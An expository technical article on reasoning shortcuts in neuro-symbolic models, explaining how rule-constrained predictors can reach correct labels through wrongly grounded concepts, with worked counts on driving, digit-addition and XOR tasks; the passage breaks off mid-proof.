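# Reasoning shortcuts and the trustworthiness of models that must obey safety and structural constraints

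## Models that reason over learned concepts to obey rules

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine learning model that reaches its output in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor turns raw input, such as a camera image, into probabilities for a list of named concepts, e.g. "pedestrian" or "red light". An inference layer then applies rules to those concepts to derive a label, e.g. "stop". People write the rules beforehand, and the literature calls them prior knowledge, or K. Developers build models this way so that the outputs obey the rules and a person can check which concepts led to which output.

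Such a model can give a correct label that satisfies the rules even though its concept "red light" responds to something other than red lights, so its outputs do not reveal the failure. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review the work on it in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* and conclude that most models of this kind are probably susceptible.

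Why build rules in at all? A plain network learns whatever its training examples reward, and nothing stops it from proposing a left turn across a solid line in a scene unlike any it has met. Where mistakes are costly, or where the law already says what to do, developers want more than a good average. Traffic is the standard case. Class hierarchies are a humbler one: a system that tags a photo "dog" should never deny that the photo shows an animal. Rules can also make up for missing labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, trained a classifier on 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, a large stock of unlabelled ones and a single rule, that each image belongs to exactly one of ten classes. Accuracy reached 98.4%, against 78.5% for a network that saw only the labelled images. (A simpler penalty on undecided predictions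 got to 96.3%, so the rule deserves only part of the credit.)

The rules use concepts because nobody can write them in terms of pixels. A pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk and a child in the midday sun have almost no pixel values in common, and no engineer could list the patterns that count as "pedestrian". People instead write the rules in terms such as "pedestrian" and "light", as in traffic law, and the network learns what each term looks like. A concept's grounding is the link between its name and whatever in the input leads the model to predict it.

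### One dashcam image, step by step

Much of the research uses a driving dataset called BDD-OIA. For *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Xu, Yang and colleagues selected 22,924 five-second clips from a larger collection, all showing busy scenes with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 explanations applied, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses the dataset, dividing its frames into 16,028 for training, 2,259 for validation and 4,548 for testing.

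Research on reasoning shortcuts treats the 21 explanations as yes-or-no concepts and links them to the actions with logical rules. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives rules under which a left turn follows when at least one concept permits it (for example, the car is in a left-turn lane) and no concept forbids it (an obstacle or a solid line on the left).

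A simplified version has three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and one rule: stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' survey, the extractor looks at a dashcam image and returns a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. If the extractor treats the concepts as independent given the image, the probability of each combination of concept values is the product of the individual probabilities.

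| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

Three of the four combinations require stopping, and their probabilities add up to 0.92, so the model stops. The green light doesn't affect the result because it isn't in the rule. Including it would split each row in two without changing any label.

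Adding up rows is also the general recipe. Write x for the input, y for a label and c for a concept vector, i.e. one complete assignment of values to all the concepts. A probabilistic predictor then computes

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) · Σ p(c | x), summing over every c for which c and y together satisfy K.

The probability of a label is the total probability of all the concept vectors that the rules allow with it. Z is a constant that makes the label probabilities sum to 1. When the rules assign exactly one label to every concept vector, as they do in the simplified driving task, Z equals 1 and has no effect. If the rules don't allow a label with any concept vector, its probability is exactly zero.

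*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other standard task, digit addition, or MNIST-Add. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, the label is their sum, and the rule is addition. To find the probability that the sum is 5, the model adds the probabilities of six digit pairs: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and the same pairs reversed. Each training example includes two images and their sum, but not the individual digits.

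Giving a model the rule for addition improves its accuracy, especially when training data is scarce. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended version of the work, reports that after 300 training pairs the model with the rule got 67% of sums right, though this figure varied widely from run to run, while an ordinary network that had to learn sums directly got 24%. With 30,000 pairs, the gap shrank to 97% against 93%. The digit reader could also be reused in a program for adding two-digit numbers. With no further training, it reached 93%, close to the 95% of a model trained on that task. Results like these gave people reason to think that such a model learns the digits themselves, and on this task, with this much data, it evidently did.

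### Four ways to combine a network with rules

The literature on reasoning shortcuts concentrates on four architectures. DeepProbLog is the best known of those that compute the sum above. Manhaeve and colleagues started from ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities, and used neural networks to supply those probabilities. Every step is differentiable, so training can propagate an error in the predicted label back through the rules and into the network. Computing the sum directly takes a lot of computation, because the 21 concepts of the full driving task have more than two million combinations and each further yes-or-no concept doubles the number. DeepProbLog therefore compiles the rules into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications, which often avoids visiting the combinations one at a time.

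The semantic loss, from the 2017 work on digit classification, turns the same kind of sum into a training penalty. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs, sampled independently, satisfy the rules. Developers choose a weight for this penalty and add it to the usual loss. For the dashcam image above, the penalty is −ln 0.92, about 0.08, if the correct label is "stop", and −ln 0.08, about 2.5, if it is "go". In the version used in shortcut research, the network predicts both concepts and labels, and it doesn't use the rules after training.

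Logic tensor networks replace probabilities with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The connectives "and" and "or" become arithmetic operations on those degrees. Training adjusts the concepts to make the rules as true as possible. At prediction time, the model takes the most probable concept vector and picks the label that fits it best. This avoids the long sum, but two logically equivalent rules can behave differently, as Marconato and colleagues note in their survey. With the usual product-based operations, if "red light" has truth 0.9, "red light or red light" has truth 0.99.

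Abductive learning works backwards from the label. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) models the method on how Charles Bowditch deciphered Mayan numerals. He guessed the value of a glyph, checked whether the dates on the tablet still added up, and revised the guess if they did not. Similarly, the network proposes concepts, and if they contradict the known label under the rules, a search finds a nearby set that does not. The network then trains on the corrected set as if it were true. Suppose the network detects neither a red light nor a pedestrian in an image labelled "stop". Adding either concept resolves the contradiction, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

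When the extractor identifies a 2 and a 3 with certainty, all four architectures should output 5, though not all of them guarantee it. They differ in speed and in how they handle uncertainty. All four can learn from labels alone, and this matters more to what the concepts come to mean than those differences do.

### Correct labels from wrong concepts

Annotating concepts is expensive. In BDD-OIA, it requires up to 21 judgements per scene on top of the choice of action. Xu and colleagues used these annotations to train their driving network on actions and explanations together, which improved the predicted actions. A typical neuro-symbolic predictor is trained only on pairs of inputs and labels. The concepts in between are latent, meaning that the training data does not include their values. Training rewards the model for assigning high probability to the correct label, and any set of concepts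 that achieves this earns the full reward.

If the extractor swapped the two labels, it would return 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "red light" on the same dashcam image. The three rows of the table that result in "stop" would still add up to 0.92, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. The same holds for every other image, so the training loss is identical and training does nothing to correct the swap. The model would also stop whenever it should if the extractor labeled both red lights and pedestrians "red light" and never used "pedestrian".

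These are reasoning shortcuts, wrong groundings that still yield correct, rule-abiding labels on the training data. Digit addition also has them when training data are sparse. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues imagine a training set with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A model that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, but it would add 4 and 2 to get 7.

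The survey acknowledges that this shortcut is acceptable for someone who needs only correct labels on familiar scenes. It becomes a problem when someone relies on the concepts themselves. In the survey's example, an autonomous ambulance reuses the extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights, but under a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. Because it mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

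Reasoning shortcuts are easy to confuse with the more familiar input shortcuts, in which a network exploits spurious features of its input. If most of the "stop" images in a training set came from one camera that stamps a watermark in the corner, a network could learn to stop for the watermark. It would then fail on images without the watermark, which has nothing to do with stopping. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights has learned a relevant feature, since pedestrians are a good reason to stop, but has assigned it to the wrong concept. Removing watermarks and other coincidental features from the images would not correct this mistake. A model can have both problems at once.

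The term "reasoning shortcut" also has another meaning in research on question answering, which can cause confusion. In 2019, Jiang and Bansal used it for language models that answer a question requiring two facts by matching keywords, without connecting the facts. That failure involves no fixed rules or named concepts, and the survey distinguishes it from the failure of neuro-symbolic predictors.

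### From symbol grounding to reasoning shortcuts

The underlying worry predates these models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a computer could mean anything without a person to interpret them, and named this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes up his example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Harnad directed the problem at purely symbolic programs and thought that a hybrid could solve it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises his proposal: something like a neural network would tie a basic set of symbols to sensory input, and the remaining symbols would be combinations of these.

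A neuro-symbolic predictor has roughly the shape Harnad had in mind, and its symbols do connect to images, but whether they connect to the right things is an open question. Harnad distinguished discrimination from identification. In the survey's reading, a system discriminates when it gives different symbols to horses and cats, and identifies when the symbol it gives to horses is the one that means "horse". The extractor with crossed names discriminates perfectly between pedestrians and red lights but identifies neither. The extractor that uses "red light" for both does not tell them apart, because it discriminates only as far as the task requires.

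The survey dates the first observations of reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic systems to DeepProbLog in 2018, though the clearest early reports are in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the extended version from the following year. One experiment there trained the model on sets of three digit images in which the third digit was the sum of the first two, with no other label. Without a corrective term in the loss, the network soon classified every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 always satisfies the rule. Another experiment used images of two coins, labelled by whether the coins had landed the same way up. Two networks each had to pick a coin and classify it as heads or tails. Of 100 runs, 56 found no satisfactory solution, 11 found the intended one, and 33 found another that was logically just as good, with heads and tails reversed or the coins exchanged. The experimenters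 had expected this because there are four equivalent solutions, and the intended one came up in a quarter of the runs that found any.

A second system that drew attention to grounding was SATNet (2019), which learned the rules of Sudoku from examples and appeared to solve puzzles given as pictures of digits. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 2020 study by Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), found that the training code had been leaking the identity of the printed digits to the network. Without the leak, accuracy on picture puzzles fell to 0%, while accuracy on puzzles given as symbols stayed at 97.6%. This was not strictly a reasoning shortcut, since the labels were wrong as well as the concepts, but it showed that a system could reason well over symbols and still be unable to learn from finished puzzles alone which picture was which digit. In *Techniques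 for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) later reached full accuracy without the leak by adding a pre-training stage that needs no digit labels.

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" in early 2023, in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*. They trained DeepProbLog on a sequence of tasks and noticed that it did not retain its concepts across the sequence. In their simplified illustration, the model must determine whether two objects share a colour. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. The model can get both tasks right with a reasoning shortcut that uses just two colour concepts, each covering one colour from each task, but it then fails when a grey object appears beside a green one. Later papers credit this work together with one by Zenan Li and colleagues from the same year.

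In March 2023, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) criticised the field in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* for generally neglecting the quality of concepts. They described a consensus that the rules would ensure good concepts and that any remaining errors were "learning artifacts". In May, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) rejected that view in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, which gave the full formal treatment of reasoning shortcuts. They defined a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training labels as well as any model can but uses concepts that differ from the true ones. Better optimisation cannot remove a shortcut defined this way, because the shortcut already scores as well as possible on the measure used in training.

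## Why correct labels do not determine the learned concepts

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. For learned concepts, the question is whether a model would have to learn the right ones given unlimited correctly labelled images and a training method that always finds the best fit. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues answered this question by counting the groundings that fit the labels perfectly, which can be done by hand for small tasks.

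### The condition that labels impose

Each training example comes from a scene with true concept values, such as "pedestrian: yes, red light: no", which form the ground-truth concept vector g. The scene produces an image x, which also depends on things the rules ignore, like the weather or the colour of the pedestrian's coat. The rules are a function β from concept vectors to labels, so the scene's label is y = β(g). The developer gets x and y but not g.

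The model has to work back from the image: it predicts a concept vector from x and applies the same β to it.

To avoid reasoning about individual images, the theory averages the extractor's predictions over all images of scenes with the same concept vector g. The result is α(g), and the function α is the model's concept map, which gives the model's prediction for each true combination of concepts. In a model with correct concepts, α(g) = g. In the driving model with crossed names, α maps "pedestrian only" to "red light only" and vice versa. For now, we assume that each true combination leads to exactly one predicted combination.

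For a scene g, the model outputs β(α(g)), and the correct label is β(g). A concept map therefore fits the labels perfectly if and only if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The intended map always passes. Other maps pass too whenever the rules assign one label to two different concept vectors, because the extractor can then output either vector in place of the other. Counting the shortcuts means going through every map α that the extractor could learn, keeping those that pass, and subtracting the intended one:

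number of deterministic shortcuts = Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1.

The sum runs over the learnable maps, and the term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The 2023 theorem counts all the maps that fit, and the later survey subtracts one from that count. A task has deterministic shortcuts when the survey's count is above zero.

The theorem assumes that the label depends on the image only through the concepts, in the way the rules prescribe; that the image always determines the concept values; and that the rules assign exactly one label to each concept vector. It also assumes that training succeeds completely, so it does not establish how much limited data and imperfect labels constrain the concepts.

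DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks have the same number of deterministic shortcuts, because the two methods differ only when concepts are uncertain, and a deterministic map leaves no concept uncertain. Marconato and colleagues show that these shortcuts also minimize the semantic loss.

### Three counts by hand

Take the rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light", with two yes-or-no concepts and training data that include all four combinations. Only a scene with neither gets the label "go", so the map must leave that scene alone. The other three combinations all get "stop", and the map may send each of them to any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that fit, out of 4⁴ = 256 conceivable ones. One of the 27 is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts. Here is the intended map next to two of the shortcuts:

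| True scene | Intended map | Names swapped | One name for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Red light only |
| Red light only | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Red light only |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light only |

Six of the 26 shortcuts get a single combination wrong, for example by missing the pedestrian only when the light is also red. Twelve get two wrong, and the other eight are wrong in every scene where the car has to stop.

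Marconato and colleagues' *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* gives a general formula for the number of maps that fit the labels in tasks like this one, where the data include every combination and the extractor can learn any map. If n concept vectors share a label, each can be mapped to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The total number of fitting maps is the product of these counts over all the labels. It equals 1 only if every label has a single concept vector, which is rare in practice.

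The number of maps that fit also grows very quickly. Suppose the developer puts the green light back as a third concept that the rule ignores. Six combinations now require stopping and two allow going, so 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 maps fit. For the full BDD-OIA driving task, Marconato and colleagues derive a count with more than 900 digits.

A second example uses two bits and the rule XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives the label 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The pairs 00 and 11 therefore share one label, and 01 and 10 share the other. The formula gives 2² × 2² = 16 fitting maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. This count assumes the extractor can look at both bits at once, so its reading of the first can depend on the second.

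Suppose instead that one small network reads a single bit and the model applies it to each bit in turn. Only four such networks are possible: one reads the bit correctly, one flips it, one always returns 0 and one always returns 1. The last two make every pair look equal, so they get 01 wrong. The flipping network turns 01 into 10, but the bits still differ, so the label is right. Only the intended map and the flip therefore fit the labels.

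The third example is the survey's tiny addition task, which has the training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 and a single network that reads each digit separately. The network can assign any value from 0 to 9 to the image of a 4, as long as the values for the 4 and the 5 add up to 9, so the first sum allows ten possibilities. The second allows six, because the value for the 3 can't exceed 5. Together they allow 10 × 6 = 60 maps from images to digits, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

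Adding two more training examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leaves only one possible map. The first forces the reader to read 5 as 5, so the original sum determines how it reads 4. The second determines how it reads 3, which in turn determines how it reads 2.

That result covers only the four digits that appear in the training data. No training example constrains how the network reads a 7, for instance. The survey's formal definition also includes misreadings of concepts outside the training data, so each of the six missing digits multiplies the count by ten. The count rises from 60 maps to 60 million, and the two extra sums reduce it to one million.

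When more than one map fits the labels, nothing in the labels would correct a run that had learned a shortcut. None of these numbers is a failure rate, though. Twenty-six shortcuts and one intended map do not imply that 26 in 27 training runs go wrong, because training may reach some maps far more easily than others.

### What makes the count large or small

Marconato and colleagues derive four causes of reasoning shortcuts from the formula: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. In principle, a developer can change any of them.

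The rules matter because they determine which concept vectors share a label. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues compare two tasks with the same two concepts, C₁ and C₂, each of which is 0 or 1. If the label is 2C₁ + C₂, the four combinations get the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only the intended map from true to learned concepts fits. If the label is "C₁ or C₂", which has the same form as the stop rule, 27 maps fit.

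Digits show the same contrast on a larger scale. When a shared reader learns from the sums of all pairs of digits, there are no shortcuts, because the sum of a digit with itself determines that digit. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser label, whether the sum is odd or even. A model can then read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 without ever getting a label wrong. More generally, it can read each digit as any of the five digits with the same parity, or it can read every digit as one with the opposite parity. With a shared reader and all pairs in the data, 2 × 5¹⁰ maps, or about 19.5 million, fit the labels.

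Adding more labels to each example reduces the number of maps that fit. If the tiny addition task also supplied the products, 20 and 6, only four of the 60 maps would remain, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. This differs from Marconato and colleagues' statement that only the intended map would remain.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of reshuffling concept values that leave every rule satisfied. In their smallest example, a model must assign the values 0 to 3 to four symbols, and the rules require only that the first and last values sum to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules.

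Checking only swaps of two values can miss some of these symmetries. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, every such swap must produce a wrong label, but that a task can meet this condition and still have shortcuts. Suppose a model looks at two clock faces and the label is the number of hours from the first to the second, counted clockwise. Swapping any two hours, such as 3 and 7, produces wrong labels. Shifting every reading by the same number of hours keeps all the labels correct, so the task has 11 shortcuts, one for each shift from 1 to 11 hours.

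The number of maps that fit the labels depends on which combinations of concepts appear in the training data. Suppose no driving scene in the data contains both a pedestrian and a red light. The labels still allow three readings of a pedestrian alone and three of a red light alone, but they now allow all four readings of the missing combination, so 36 maps fit. Nine of them map "both" to "neither". A model with one of those nine maps would be right on every training scene but would drive on at a red light with someone in the road.

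The MNIST-EvenOdd dataset, which never pairs an even digit with an odd one, has the same weakness. The even sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd ones are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. Once a shared reader assigns a value to 8, the even sums determine its values for the other even digits. Six choices for 8 keep every value between 0 and 9. The odd digits also allow six choices, so 36 maps fit the training sums, including the correct one. Marconato and colleagues give 49 in their appendix, but listing the cases yields 36. One of the shortcuts reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 and still gets every training sum right. Adding one mixed example, 0 + 1 = 1, would eliminate all 35 shortcuts.

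More data of the same kind would not eliminate any of these maps. The condition β(α(g)) = β(g) applies once to each combination of concepts, however many images of it the training set contains. Ten thousand more photographs of red lights would repeat a requirement that all 27 driving maps already meet. Extra images help the network recognise red lights at night or in the rain, which improves its labels, but they don't affect which concept it assigns to red lights. Where the data already include every combination, as in the stop rule and XOR examples, there are no new ones to collect.

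The annotator labels only a consequence of the concepts the network has to predict, so more examples do not necessarily determine those concepts. In ordinary supervised learning, more examples of a class do determine what belongs in it, because the annotator labels the class itself.

The next cause is the training objective, since the condition assumes that the model is trained only to predict the labels correctly. A developer can add a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image from the concepts and separate style variables. The model must then give different scenes different concept vectors. For the stop rule, this leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign vectors to the three stopping scenes, instead of 27. It rules out the map that sends everything to "red light", but not the one that swaps the names, because a consistent swap loses no information.

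Annotating concepts changes the objective more directly. If annotators mark the concepts in scenes with only a pedestrian, and the model fits those annotations, then the mapping for that combination is fixed and 9 maps remain. Each combination that the rules leave ambiguous may need its own annotations, at least when the extractor is flexible enough to treat each one separately.

An extractor with less freedom can learn fewer maps. Reading one bit at a time cut the number of maps that fit the XOR labels from 16 to 2. The effect is stronger with three bits and a label for whether their sum is odd. A network that sees all three bits at once has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps that fit the labels, while one that applies the same reader to each bit has only one, because flipping all three bits changes whether the sum is odd. For the addition of two digits, with all pairs in the data, there are about 5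 × 10⁷⁸ maps for a network that sees both digits at once and one for a shared reader.

For the stop rule, a similar restriction would let the "pedestrian" output respond only to pedestrians and the "red light" output only to lights, leaving only the intended map. But the two digits arrive as separate images, whereas a dashcam frame shows pedestrians and lights together. Each output of the extractor depends on the whole frame, so nothing in the architecture prevents the "red light" output from responding to pedestrians.

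### Mixtures, and what a count of zero guarantees

A real extractor need not interpret a concept the same way in every image. A network might classify pedestrians as "pedestrian" by day and "red light" by night. Since α averages over images, it would then split "pedestrian only" between two concept vectors, say 70% to one and 30% to the other. Both vectors lead to "stop", so the predicted labels are still all correct. The proportions are arbitrary, so any two maps that fit the labels can be mixed in infinitely many ways that fit equally well.

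For predictors that use probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues prove that counting only deterministic maps misses nothing essential. The deterministic maps that fit are like the corners of a shape, and their mixtures fill in the rest. Every such mixture also fits, and under the assumptions above, every concept distribution that fits is one of these mixtures.

Most extractors predict each concept independently, so they cannot represent some of these mixtures on a single image. To represent an equal mixture of "pedestrian only" and "red light only", an independent extractor would have to give each concept a probability of 0.5, which also gives "neither" a probability of 0.25. The label "stop" then gets only 0.75, so training moves the model away from the mixture and towards one definite answer. Training does not penalize all uncertainty, however. An extractor that is certain of a red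 light and gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.5 still predicts "stop" with certainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes a model of this kind as committing to a single option among those that the data cannot tell apart, with no evidence for preferring it.

The absence of deterministic shortcuts ensures correct concepts only if the inference layer also satisfies a condition that Bortolotti and colleagues call extremality. Suppose a model splits its probability, in any proportion, between two concept vectors whose most probable labels differ. Extremality requires the highest label probability under the split to be lower than the better of the two that the vectors would give on their own. In digit addition, the pair 0 and 1 gives the sum 1 with certainty, and the pair 0 and 2 gives the sum 2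 with certainty. Under probabilistic logic, a 60–40 split between these pairs lowers the highest label probability from 1 to 0.6.

An inference layer that added up only the most probable pair of digits would break the condition. Given the 60–40 split, it would output the sum 1 with full confidence, so training for certainty about the label would not push the 60% toward 100%. The model could keep assigning a large probability to a wrong digit indefinitely. According to Marconato and colleagues, extremality holds for probabilistic predictors and the semantic loss, and for logic tensor networks with standard fuzzy operators.

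Assuming extremality, Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the correct concepts. Suppose a perfectly fitting model spreads its probability over several concept vectors for the same scene. If any of them led to a different label, extremality would make the probability of the correct label less than 1, and the fit would not be perfect. Every vector must therefore lead to the correct label, so choosing one for each scene gives a deterministic map that also fits the labels. If any chosen vector were wrong, that map would be a shortcut. The task has none, so the model can assign probability only to the true concepts.

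Full digit addition with a shared reader meets these requirements, which is consistent with DeepProbLog's success in reusing its digit reader for longer numbers. The theorem is much less useful for an unrestricted extractor, where the count reaches zero only if each label has a single concept vector, and then anyone could look up the concepts from the label. In practice, a developer who wants the guarantee has to get it from the architecture, the objective or a richer set of labels.

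Bortolotti and colleagues extend both results to models that learn their rules as well as their concepts. They count pairs of concept maps and learned rule sets, excluding those that differ from the truth only by a consistent renaming.

### When the assumptions fail

Marconato and colleagues need only their first assumption to show that labels cannot single out the concepts when several concept vectors share a label. This assumption is that the label depends on the image through the listed concepts, in the way the rules prescribe. Their count of reasoning shortcuts, and the guarantee that holds when that count is zero, require all three assumptions.

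The first assumption fails if the rules are incomplete. Suppose the training data include cars that stop at stop signs, but the rules mention only pedestrians and red lights. For a scene with only a stop sign, correct concepts would lead to "go", but the label is "stop". To match the label, the model must report a pedestrian or a red light that isn't there. If we count the stop sign as a third property of the scene, seven of the eight kinds of scene require stopping, and the model can map each to any of the three concept vectors that imply "stop". That gives 3⁷ = 2,187 maps that fit the labels, and the intended map isn't among them. Training the model to fit the labels more closely therefore makes its concepts less accurate on such scenes, because it learns to use concepts like "red light" for things the rules omit.

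When the intended mapping itself breaks the rules, subtracting one for it no longer makes sense, and the verification procedure by Takemura and colleagues reports the violation as an error. This check requires someone to know and state the intended mapping, and it reveals a gap in the rules only if the stated constraints reflect what the data contain.

Real datasets contain such mismatches. Marconato and colleagues found that many BDD-OIA images are labelled as allowing a left turn even though annotators marked the concepts needed for one as absent. The annotations are more at fault than the traffic rules, but training a model to satisfy both the labels and the rules creates the same pressure to predict concepts that the annotations contradict.

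The second assumption, that the image reveals every concept, fails whenever something blocks the view. Suppose a parked van could hide a pedestrian, and in one in five such images somebody is behind it and the label is "stop". The best possible prediction for such an image is a 0.2 chance of "stop". An ideal extractor produces this prediction by giving "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, but an extractor that swaps the names "pedestrian" and "red light" produces it too, by giving 0.2 to "red light". The names therefore remain ambiguous. Even the ideal extractor no longer has the map α(g) = g, because it gives only 0.2 to pedestrians who are really there, so it doesn't meet the standard of a theorem that equates correct concepts with that map.

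Marconato and colleagues consider the assumption satisfied for digit addition and for BDD-OIA. This is reasonable for clean images of digits but seems less reasonable for BDD-OIA, whose makers deliberately chose crowded street scenes, where people and vehicles must often block one another from view.

The third assumption, that each concept vector has one label, can fail under traffic law. If a rule permits either stopping or going on an amber light, and drivers do each half the time, a model with correct concepts predicts "amber" and gives each label a probability of 0.5. Another model could predict "red" with a probability of 0.5 and "green" with 0.5 for the same light, and its labels would match the data equally well. Neither "always red" nor "always green" would fit the data, so a count of deterministic maps would miss this shortcut. Marconato and colleagues prove that such solutions can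 exist when a concept vector can have more than one label, and that in some tasks they are the only ones that fit.

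## How much label accuracy says about concept accuracy

Shortcut counts apply to models that fit every label. Trained models get some labels wrong, and the label error is often all a developer can measure. If a model gets 1% of labels wrong, the largest share of concepts it can get wrong ranges from about 0.5% to 100%, depending on the rules, the data and the extractor.

### Perfect labels, unlimited concept risk

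Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, compare two averages. Label risk is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Concept risk is the same average for the true concept vector. The gap between them is the shortcut risk:

shortcut risk = concept risk − label risk.

If the rules are right, the true concept vector is one of those that lead to the correct label, so its probability can't exceed the label's. The shortcut risk is therefore never negative when both averages cover the same data.

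Suppose the dashcam image from earlier shows a red light and no pedestrian. The extractor with the right names gives that combination a probability of 0.72 and "stop" a probability of 0.92, so the concept loss is 0.33 and the label loss is 0.08. With the names swapped, the label loss is still 0.08, but the true combination gets a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the concept loss rises to 3.9. Greater confidence widens the gap: if the swapped extractor gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "red light", the label loss falls to 0.01 and the concept loss rises to 9.2.

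How far label accuracy and concept accuracy can differ depends on how much a label narrows down the possible concepts. Yang and colleagues measure this by knowledge complexity, the average number of concept vectors that a label rules out. A high value means the rules are informative, not complicated. Under the two-concept stop rule, "stop" rules out one of the four concept vectors and "go" rules out three. If 75% of the training scenes have the label "stop", the knowledge complexity is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The maximum is 3, because a correct label never rules out the true concept vector.

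Yang and colleagues prove that if the knowledge complexity is below its maximum and the extractor can learn any function of the image, some extractor has zero label risk and infinite concept risk. This happens if the extractor puts all its probability on a wrong concept vector that leads to the right label. The true vector then gets probability zero, and −ln 0 is infinite. In their proof, the model predicts wrong concepts on every input. Under the stop rule, it can't do that and still get every label right, because only one combination of concepts gives "go". The theorem still holds, because an infinite loss on one kind of scene makes the average loss infinite.

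This also means that a model has infinite concept risk even if it is confidently wrong about only 0.1% of scenes. Unlike the risk, the share of scenes with wrong concepts has an upper limit, which is 75% in this example.

Knowledge complexity also doesn't determine the number of shortcuts. If only 10% of scenes require stopping, knowledge complexity rises to 2.8, but the same 26 shortcuts still fit the labels, though they affect fewer scenes.

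In experiments, the measure roughly predicted digit accuracy. Yang and colleagues built six training sets for digit addition, each with 30,000 pairs. On average, a sum left between 7.4 and 8.8 possible digit pairs, depending on the set. For models trained with the semantic loss, digit accuracy fell from 34% on the most informative set to 9% on the least informative. However, DeepProbLog did best on the third set, and repeated runs often differed by more than 20 percentage points.

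Yang and colleagues also derive finite bounds for extractors with less freedom, such as those with confidence limited by smoothing. These bounds can be loose. If the most probable concept vector is at most ten times as probable as the least probable one, their bound on the shortcut risk for the stop rule is 3.45, but that limit on confidence alone keeps the risk below 3.44.

### When a small label error does limit concept error

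*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) gives a more useful guarantee. It covers tasks like digit addition, where each example has k separate images and one shared extractor reads them all. An error here is a wrong answer, regardless of the model's confidence.

Their condition on the rules, which they call unambiguity, concerns examples in which all k images have the same concept value. Two such examples with different values must have different labels. Addition satisfies this, because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different sums. XOR doesn't, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

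The proof considers one mistake happening k times. Let E(i→j) be the probability that a random image shows the value i and the model reads it as j. If the k images come from independent draws, the chance that all of them show i and the model reads them all as j is E(i→j)ᵏ. Unambiguity guarantees a wrong label whenever this happens, so

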